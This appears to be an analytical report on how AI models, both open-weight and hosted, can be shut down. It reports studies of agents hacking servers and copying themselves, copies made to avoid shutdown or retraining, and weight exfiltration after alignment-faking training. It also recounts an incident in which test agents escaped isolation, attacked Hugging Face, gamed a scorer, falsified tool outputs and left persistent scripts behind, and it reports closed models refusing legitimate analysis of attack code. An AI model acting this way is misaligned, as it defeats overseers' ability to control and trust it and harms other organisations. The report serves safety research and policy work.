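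The estimated gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. This may be because some developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. If so, the smaller estimates understate the gap. However, a second Artificial Analysis index, which Willison quotes, put Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of every closed model mentioned except Claude Opus 5.5. All these comparisons leave out unreleased closed models, so the laboratories' real lead is probably longer.

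Models that fit on a home computer are slightly further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best model able to run on one high-end gaming graphics card, then priced at under $2,500, matched the best models of any kind from six to twelve months earlier. Such a card has 32 GB of memory, enough for the 4-bit versions of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

A government that discovers a dangerous ability in a new closed model may therefore have only a few months in which a shutdown order to one company would be enough. After that, anyone may be able to download a model with much the same ability, and perhaps a year after the discovery, such a model may run on a gaming computer.

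The developer's safeguards also become much less effective once the weights are published. A company that hosts its own model can monitor requests and ban users, but nobody can do that for a model running on a stranger's machine. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially harmful biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the newer model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They wrote for Anthropic, which sells the Claude models and competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai.

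### The case for publishing weights

People who favour open release usually see the lack of a central off switch as an advantage. A customer of a closed model can lose access overnight. Rai mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. A hospital or ministry that had built its systems on downloaded weights would not have lost access. Hugging Face describes governments adapting open models to local data, under their own laws and on domestic hardware, to depend less on foreign cloud companies. The same features that make a model hard to recall also protect its users from a developer that raises prices, goes bankrupt or obeys a hostile government.

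Published weights also help scientists, who can inspect a model's internal workings, change them and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same weights. This is difficult if a company can alter or retire the model at any time. Much research on making AI safe needs this kind of access. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that, among papers from 2026 in its sample that used several families of models, 87.2% included an open-weight one and 62.1% included Qwen.

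Privacy and cost matter more to businesses. A law firm can run a model on its own computers without sending clients' documents to anyone, and hosts that offer the same weights have to compete on price. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists data privacy, value for money, and the ability to audit and modify a model among the reasons for adopting one.

Defenders against cyberattacks sometimes need open models as well. In 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff wanted AI help analysing the attack code they had captured. The AI Wire reports that leading closed models refused because their safeguards treated the work as hacking. The staff did the analysis with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. GLM-5.2 was useful here because it would help with almost anything, a trait SaferAI counted against it.

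Krywko reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a future dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI has a stake in the argument because it earns most of its money from closed models. Moonshot and Alibaba have a stake on the other side.

### How much risk a release adds

Open models can help criminals, but so can closed models, search engines and textbooks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that the fair measure is therefore the *marginal risk*, meaning the harm that a release adds to what would have happened anyway:

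marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Publishing one more model changes little if a fraudster can already get the same help from a dozen others. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had not compared the help a model gives with the help already available elsewhere, and it is reasonable to ask anyone who wants to restrict a release to make that comparison.

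In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first, and Fasano and colleagues say those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Within about five months Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities of the same kind. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, although it could also help defenders.

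Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, was less worried. In early autumn, over a month after the weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and wrote that even an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". A rush of critical software flaws followed, in what some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but admitted to being nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period of emergency repairs.

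Developers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used these fixes during that delay to work out how to attack six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. In one case, an attacker could take files from a user's computer if the user just visited a web page. Lambert replies that finding such a flaw is one step of several, since a criminal still has to set up the page and get victims to visit it. That is true, but criminals have known how to do these later steps for decades.

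The evidence so far supports neither the claim that releasing GLM-5.3 caused a catastrophe nor the claim that it made no difference. The flaws that became known in October don't show how much difference the release made, because closed models also find flaws and nobody has worked out how many of the attacks used an open model.

Marginal risk also leaves out two things that matter for shutdown. First, the baseline rises with each release, because a published model counts as part of what criminals already have when the next developer decides whether to publish. Five releases that each raise the expected harm by 10% can each look minor, but together they raise it by 61%. Second, estimates can be wrong, and the harm from an error depends on whether anyone can correct it. If testers miss a dangerous ability in a closed model, the developer can block it or withdraw the model a week later, but in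 a published model the ability stays available for good. A published model is therefore less safe to release than a closed one with the same estimated marginal risk, and should have to meet a higher standard of testing beforehand. A developer could also offer the model as a service first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but leave months instead of twelve days for problems to appear.

### The largest models still need servers

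A common reply is that the most capable open models are too big for most people to run. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). By the memory rule, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 GB of memory, so one copy, with some room for working memory, needs three such servers, or 24 chips. Few individuals own that much hardware. The owners are mostly companies, universities and governments, which the authorities can identify and which have a lot to lose by ignoring an order.

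This is a good argument about large numbers of running copies, since a thousand copies would need 24,000 chips. For now, the need for so many chips gives governments a practical way to limit how widely the strongest open models run.

Hardware limits are weaker against a user who needs only one copy, because that user can rent servers instead of buying them. At the prices that Air and colleagues quote for H100s, 24 chips cost between about $60 and $96 an hour, which a small company or a criminal gang could afford. The cloud company could cut such a customer off, but it would first have to notice what the customer was running. Patient users may not need AI chips at all. The AI Wire reports that compressed builds of models with up to roughly 2.8 trillion parameters are available for llama.cpp, which can run on ordinary processors and memory, though a model that size would be very slow.

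The compressed weights of Kimi K3 fit on a single two-terabyte drive, and a one-gigabit connection can download them in a little over three hours. Someone who can't run the model now can keep the drive until better hardware is cheap enough. The shortage of servers limits who can use the model this year, but it doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

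## Experiments in which AI agents copy themselves

Published weights spread because people download them, but an agent that copies itself could spread without human help. Whether agents could build up a population this way depends partly on *capability*, which is whether an agent can copy itself when told to, and partly on *propensity*, which is whether it tries without being told. The two need separate experiments. Researchers measure capability by telling an agent to copy itself and counting the working copies, and they measure propensity by giving it some other job, leaving it able to copy itself, and checking whether it tries.

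If an agent copies only its harness, instructions and memory, and not its weights, the new copy still depends on a model running somewhere else.

### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

In the early experiments, the agents didn't have to break into any system. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) tested two models and counted a trial as a success if the agent started a second AI that had the same functions, ran separately and didn't shut down afterwards. This sometimes took more than 30 steps. Critics thought "red line" overstated the result, because the agents had copied a working installation to another place on the same computer, which is much easier than getting a large model out of a guarded data centre and running it across many chips. They also pointed out that anyone could pack a language model into an ordinary computer virus, and that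 the resulting self-replicating AI might be no more dangerous than the virus itself.

In a larger study from March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues gave 32 models ten trials each, and 11 of the models copied themselves. The agents had access to the target but no instructions, so they had to work out how their own software ran, move the weights and code, install whatever the target lacked, and start both the model and its harness. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Some agents did things nobody had asked for, such as killing other programs that got in the way.

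OpenAI and Google had tested their own leading models on parts of the replication task and reported that the models could do only a few of them. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University objected that the companies had published too little about their harnesses for others to repeat the tests. The objection is reasonable, since a better harness can make the same model look much more capable. But the Fudan team's own test was fairly easy. The "target device" was a virtual environment on a physical server in the laboratory, so the experiment tested whether a model could install itself but left out most of what would make escape difficult.

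RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, covers more of the steps an agent would need to copy itself, but tests them separately. Its tasks include obtaining money or servers, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, installing them elsewhere and staying in place. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when a single success in ten attempts was enough. That standard is easier than it sounds, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. A real agent would also have to complete the steps in sequence, and one with a 50% chance at each of four steps would complete all four about 6% of the time.

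AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that success on the institute's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These tasks were simplified too, but the results are still useful for showing the trend because the same organisation ran the tests throughout.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a study by Air and colleagues, the first experiment in which agents had to hack a second machine before copying themselves to it. The agent ran on one machine, and the other ran a small web application with one security flaw of a well-known kind. The researchers prompted the agent to break in, find login details and set up a complete working copy of itself. The prompt included the target's name but no description of the flaw, and nobody helped the agent after that.

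The open models used two agents. The first broke in and then launched the second to do the copying, so that neither would run out of context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A run succeeded if the model on the hacked machine answered requests.

The Claude and GPT models are closed, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead of their own. Their results show how well a strong agent can install a different model on a hacked machine. Air and colleagues treat these results as a rough guide to what open models will be able to do once they are as capable as the closed ones.

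| Agent's model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 0 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
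| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |

The rate excluding refusals is the better guide to what an open model would do, because a criminal running Qwen can train the refusals away, and Air and colleagues got around them just by describing the task differently. For a closed model, the rate in all runs may be fairer, because its developer can add further safeguards and ban the customer.

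Each rate comes from a few dozen runs. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3.6-27B is about 22% to 47%, so its apparent tie with GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that the two perform equally well. They also used different harnesses. But chance can't explain the rise among the Claude models. The interval is roughly 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6, which came out nine months later. Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model.

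Nearly all of that improvement came in the steps after the break-in. Apart from the refusals, the three Claude models gained full control of the target in every run but one. Opus 4 then moved the weights across in only 8 of 35 runs. Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 of 37 runs but rarely got the model to respond. Opus 4.6 could generally do both. Companies want agents that can move large files and start inference servers, so agents will probably keep getting better at this half of replication whether or not companies teach them to hack.

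Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved the machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself and used them as the starting point for attacks on new targets with different flaws. The success rate was 19% for the first step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The falling rates don't necessarily mean the copies were worse, because a copy has the same weights as the original and the targets differed from step to step.

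In the most striking result, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself along a chain of four rented servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one prompt on the Canadian server. It hacked the American server, installed itself there and passed on the prompt. The American copy did the same to the Finnish server, and the Finnish copy to the Indian one. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers stopped there, although the last copy was working and could have attacked another machine.

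The chain is a demonstration and doesn't show how often such an attempt would succeed. If each step succeeded a third of the time, about one attempt in 27 would complete all three.

### How far the results carry over to real networks

Real servers would be harder to break into than the targets Air and colleagues built, which had no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated requests, and stored login details where real applications rarely do. The agents also didn't have to find targets. The prompt named the target, and in the four-server chain the researchers configured each machine so that this name led to the next one. Suitable servers are also scarce on the open internet. For these reasons, neither 33% nor 81% should be used to calculate R.

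In some ways, these experiments may understate what agents can do. Air and colleagues did not tune their harnesses or train any model for the task, and many failures after an agent broke in happened because transfers timed out or contexts filled up. An attacker with enough time could fix some of these problems. AI agents have also hacked systems outside the laboratory, as in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

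Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told *The Guardian* that the world was rapidly nearing a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", according to Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were calmer, and said the bigger worry was criminals using agents to automate existing hacking techniques. The experiment fits their worry better than Ladish's, since every agent in it was following instructions. But this distinction may not help much in stopping a self-replicating agent, because its copies would keep running even if police arrested the criminal who released it.

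### Spreading to ordinary machines

The scarcity of servers with AI chips may be a weaker barrier than it seems. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an AI-driven worm that could also use machines without such chips. The worm installed an open-weight model on each captured machine with a suitable GPU. On weaker machines it ran only the harness, which sent requests to a model on a captured GPU machine.

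The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and connected devices. On average it gained full control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them, or 62% of the network. Its longest line of descent was seven generations. As in the Palisade study, the researchers had chosen the flaws, so the 62% figure is weak evidence of how far the worm would spread on a well-kept company network. They had also deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide.

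An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop it by repairing the flaws it uses. Guan and colleagues' worm worked out a new attack for each machine, and it used three flaws that became public only after its model was trained. Patching one flaw would block one route, but the worm would look for others. Copies on weak machines share models that run on GPU machines and can't do anything without them, so defenders could target the GPU machines. Cleaning one would disable the copies that rely on it, at least until they found another. Guan and colleagues stress that no single machine supports the whole population.

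Anthropic has studied even smaller devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimated in October that small models might be only months from replicating across smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, completed the whole sequence, as did stronger models.

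Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The forecast also depends on the tests resembling real devices. The tests were simplified, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that they lacked some security steps. A model that can handle the simplified version might still fail against a properly protected device, though many cheap devices aren't properly protected.

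Such a population would grow slowly, and Zhou and Freeman suggest it would take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month. Defenders would have far longer to react than if each copy took under an hour. The clean-up might be much worse, because hardly anyone checks what software is running on appliances such as ovens. In that respect, the outbreak would be more like Conficker than like an outbreak confined to GPU servers.

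### Copying without being told to

All of those experiments measured whether agents were able to copy themselves. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how inclined they are to do so, by giving 21 models a job in which making copies could be useful. In the first of two scenarios, the agent managed its own service on a group of servers and had to keep response times under 50 milliseconds as demand rose and fell. Nobody told it to replicate, but it could start more copies of the service with one command, and the task required a few.

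The researchers ran ten trials per model and counted how often an agent made more copies than it needed. Qwen2.5-72B made too many in every trial, 66 copies in total. Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many and created 20, or two per trial. Both models fixed the slow service every time, so a test that recorded only success would have rated them the same. GPT-4o made too many in only one trial but created 38 copies in total. If two copies per trial were enough, as the Claude results suggest, that one trial must have produced at least 20.

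Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. That phrase seems too strong for the load-balancing results. Adding copies is the normal response to heavy demand, and these copies stayed on servers the operator controlled, where it could remove them. An agent that starts six copies when two would do isn't escaping, though it is wasteful and might run up a large bill.

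The follow-up tests are more informative about whether the models follow instructions. When the instructions forbade using more of the servers' resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini made them in only 20% of trials, down from 90%. Qwen3-32B still made copies in 90% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in every trial, though it never made more copies than the job required. In a version with a threat of shutdown, none of the four models copied itself more often than in the standard test.

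Other experiments have produced behaviour closer to escape. Pan and colleagues gave an agent an unrelated task and left signs that people meant to shut it down. In some trials it copied itself elsewhere to keep pursuing its goal. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in between 35% and 80% of trials, against 0.5% in the comparison condition.

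By contrast, AISI had studied more than 30 systems over two years by late 2025 and had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The findings are compatible, because researchers had given the models that tried to copy themselves a reason to do so, such as an approaching shutdown or an objectionable retraining plan. No one knows how often ordinary use creates a similar situation. Air and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as developers train agents for longer tasks, because an agent that stays running is more likely to finish. This prediction is plausible but rests mainly on theory.

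A low propensity to self-copy is also much less reassuring in open models than in closed ones. If a model never copies itself unless asked, its developer can control who gets to ask as long as the weights are private. Once the weights are published, anyone can ask, and one person among the thousands who download the model would be enough to make it copy itself.

### Agents that leave the weights behind

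An agent can spread without copying its weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 forum essay, considers agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, hold an agent's instructions and character and distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are more than two million times larger. The harness is free to download.

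In the essay's harmless example, a user asks her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent uses her account at a cloud company to create a server, installs OpenClaw, copies its files across and starts the new agent. By morning there are two agents with the same character and much the same goals. Neither has its own weights, and both send their requests to a model that a company hosts.

That dependence is the main reason these agents should be easier to stop, and it is also why Pan and colleagues mainly tested open models. The essay describes four ways to shut down such agents and problems with each.

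- A hosting company can switch off the server, provided it knows about it. An agent that isn't visibly harming anyone looks like any other small web application. It might also move to a network of computers that no single company runs.
- The company that hosts the model can block the agent's requests. But the agent can disguise the requests or switch to another supplier.
- Banks and card companies can cut off the money that pays for servers and requests. This is harder with cryptocurrency, and some hosting is free.
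- Security researchers can use flaws in the harness to disable it, until its developers fix them.

Blocking requests is probably the strongest of these. When the essay appeared in early 2026, only a few companies had models good enough to run an agent for long, so together they could have stopped most of such a population. As open models improve, an agent that loses access to a closed model can switch to an open one on a commercial host or on its own machine. It is then about as hard to stop as an agent that copied its weights from the start.

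These agents can also change as they spread. An agent may add a line to its own instructions, which its copies inherit. If the line helps them survive, agents with it will become more common, even if no one planned it. This might make the population harder to remove, though many variants would fail. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, with more scams, spam and stolen computing power, rather than to a catastrophe. Computer viruses can also be hard to remove. In 2021 police in eight countries seized servers and arrested people behind the Emotet malware, but it was spreading again within a year.

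### Replication in company safety frameworks

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that name dangerous abilities and state what the company must do before releasing a model that has them. Replication used to be prominent in these documents. Pan and colleagues write that OpenAI's first version counted self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. According to Air and colleagues, the second version, from 2025, moved replication from the abilities OpenAI tracks to those it only researches, so replication no longer determines whether a model can be released.

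Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could replicate on its own. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require those safeguards. Version 3.0, in 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

There are reasonable arguments for giving replication less weight. Self-copying does no damage unless the agent can also break into machines or pay for them, so a company might do better to set limits on hacking. Holding back a closed model also does nothing about open models that can already copy themselves. But both companies relaxed their rules while the measured ability to replicate was rising quickly. Opus 4.6 was also far better than any of the open models at installing Qwen on a hacked machine, so a closed model can add to the danger even if its own weights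 never leave the company's control. Anthropic still studies replication, as Zhou and Freeman's tests show, but under its current thresholds, passing those tests would not be enough to require ASL-3 safeguards for a model.

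## How a developer shuts down a model it hosts

A closed model that runs only on its developer's servers is the easiest to stop, but stopping it still takes several steps. Someone or something has to raise an alert, and a person or a program has to decide to act. Engineers then end the agents' sessions, revoke their credentials, stop inference and restrict access to the weights. In July 2026 OpenAI had to do all of this with a model that had attacked another company.

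### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack using ExploitGym, in which an agent attacks a piece of software through a known flaw and retrieves a hidden code as proof. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI left out many of its usual safeguards and relied on isolation to contain the models. The isolation failed, and agents reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Two models took part in the attack. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

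Nobody had told the agents to attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

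The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Warning | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | Warning | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
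| 4–7 July | Warning | Agents overload an internal service. Responders find that agents had taken control of it, rebuild it and revoke their credentials. Testing resumes on 7 July. |
| 8 July | Intrusion | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Intrusion | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Disclosure | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents and says it doesn't know which model they use. |
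| 17 July | Disclosure | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | Detection | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the test at 17:37. |
| 20 July | Attribution | The two companies discover that they are investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI blocks the test from running. |
| 21 July | Disclosure | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
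| 23 July | Containment | OpenAI's staff report that they have stopped all work using the research model's family and locked down the weights. |
| 25 July | Containment | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the research model and of models derived from it. |
| 29 July | Containment | OpenAI shuts down one more version, which it had missed. |

Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. This protected Hugging Face but did not stop the agents, because they were running at OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July, agents went on to attack OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI was the only company that could have switched off the model, but during those six days it did not know that its model was the attacker.

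### What each step leaves running

An alert does not stop an AI agent by itself. On 19 July, another five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the agents. Within three hours of the alert, they had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised it.

Sometimes the monitor raises no alert. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Agents may also tamper with the records a monitor reads. METR found signs of falsified tool outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident, most of them small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see.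 The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters to anyone planning to rely on such logs.

The agents also keep running while someone decides what to do. A program can decide in seconds, but it will sometimes stop legitimate work. If a monitor wrongly flags one session in 100,000, a service with ten million sessions a day would stop 100 by mistake. Customers could probably put up with that, but not with a program that shut down the whole service each time. It therefore makes sense to let software end single sessions and leave larger shutdowns to people, unless the danger is too severe to allow even a short delay.

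Ending a session stops one agent. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. The choice of level matters when there are many agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands in its July tests and could hardly have reviewed them one by one. Programs that an agent started can also keep running after it stops. Some agents in the July incident set up automatic triggers that sent information to the message board after the agents had finished. Others installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disable 311 file repositories the agents had used for messages.

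Credentials are the passwords, keys and digital tokens that let an agent into other systems. Revoking them leaves the agent running but locks it out, unless it has other credentials or can make new ones. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet three days later. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to make themselves administrators again. A developer can revoke only the credentials it controls, so Hugging Face had to replace its own.

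Stopping inference is much more thorough, because no agent can take another step without its model. If the software commands fail, the data centre's operator can still cut the power. The hard part is listing every place where the model runs. In Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, Steve Newman imagines an engineer trying to turn off GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. The engineer would have to stop ChatGPT, several services for programmers and an unknown number of internal experiments, perhaps dozens of systems in all. Microsoft also ran GPT-4, so OpenAI would have needed its help.

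OpenAI's research model should have been far easier to shut down, since it had no customers and few staff used it. OpenAI still took ten days from the alert to shut down the last version it found. That version was a *checkpoint*, a set of weights saved during training, and OpenAI had missed it because it handled little traffic.

Stopping inference leaves the model's stored copies intact, and someone may load one again by accident. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because users had taught it to post offensive messages. A week later, Microsoft put it back online by mistake during testing.

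Locking up the weights makes such a mistake less likely. OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. This leaves at least one stored copy, from which authorised staff could restart the model. Deleting every copy would prevent that, but it would also destroy evidence investigators might need later. Even locking up the weights hampered the investigation, because METR could not run experiments on the model that had led the attack.

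A developer must also decide which related models to stop. OpenAI shut down the research model's derivatives but kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol. It says the commercial version has safeguards that the tested one lacked. It also says that in later tests, the instructions and harness it uses for customers could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

### Whether any weights left OpenAI

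Agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, so it would have been useful for the company to say plainly whether any model weights left it. OpenAI has not reported that any did, but its technical report doesn't expressly rule it out, and METR did not examine how far the break-in went.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the research model ever ran on computers that OpenAI didn't control. The agents acted on other companies' machines by sending them commands. Once OpenAI stopped inference, any script still running on those machines had no model to direct it.

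The incident is therefore good evidence that a model can do harm far outside its developer's systems while its weights stay on them. It also shows that a developer can lose track of versions of a model on its own machines. But it provides very little evidence about stopping copies elsewhere, because none have been reported. If an agent had installed the weights on a rented server, nothing OpenAI did to its own systems would have stopped that copy. At first, Hugging Face did not know whether its attacker was a company's hosted model or an open-weight one, which no developer could have switched off.

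The incident was also a weak test of shutting down an AI that tries to avoid it. In the reasoning METR examined, agents that wanted to falsify their records were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and none wrote about deceiving people. An agent that wanted to keep running could have used the same skills to hide from the responders, and five and a half hours would have been plenty of time.

### What OpenAI changed

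OpenAI's most important change is that responders are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish that a severe alert about it is false. An automatic monitor now reads the models' *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, along with the actions themselves. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and responders have 30 minutes to rule out a real problem before they are expected to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

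Staff let the test keep running on 27 June because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need a reason to continue. If responders had paused the agents within half an hour of the alert on 19 July, the pause would have come about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

OpenAI is also building tools that can stop every evaluation of a given type at once, and a system that ends an evaluation if nobody responds to the alert. It is setting clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. It eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems.

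OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It had similar monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests. The claim is plausible because the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky.

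The claim is weaker than a successful test on a new incident would be, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from this attack and so knew what to look for. Models may also come to reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI had warnings weeks before the breach. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about it or did not grasp its significance. An alert sent a day early would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test.

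OpenAI also paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had also delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

### Why a company might not press the button

Vermeer, the RAND scientist, doubts that companies will want to use a kill switch, because a shutdown has operational and competitive costs, Hall reports.

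A simple calculation shows why. A pause is worthwhile if

chance of harm without the pause > cost of the pause ÷ size of the harm it would prevent

Suppose a pause would cost a company $10 million and prevent an accident that does $1 billion of damage. The pause is worth it for society as a whole if the chance of the accident is above 1%. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, the pause is worth it for the company only if the chance is above 10%. Between 1% and 10%, the company does better by carrying on, even though society would be better off if it paused. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation narrow this gap by making the company bear more of the harm.

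Customers who depend on the model lose too, and they will complain at once. Newman points out that shareholders, employees and customers know exactly what they would lose in a shutdown, whereas the benefit is spread across everyone and consists of avoiding a disaster that might never have happened anyway. A successful shutdown can even look like a mistake. If NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, there would have been no explosion to prove the engineers' warnings right.

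Newman also expects people to wait for better evidence until it is nearly or actually too late. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have meant a long delay. Managers kept hoping the forecast would allow it to stay. By the time they could be sure a hurricane was coming, they could no longer move the rocket.

Newman's main example is OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back under pressure from people around the company. Employees had been about to sell shares at a reported company valuation of $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. One reader replied that the board failed because it never gave a convincing reason, and that a shutdown with a real reason would not be reversed. The reply is partly persuasive, since removing a manager is not much like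 stopping a dangerous machine. But the first signs of danger from an AI may not be convincing either.

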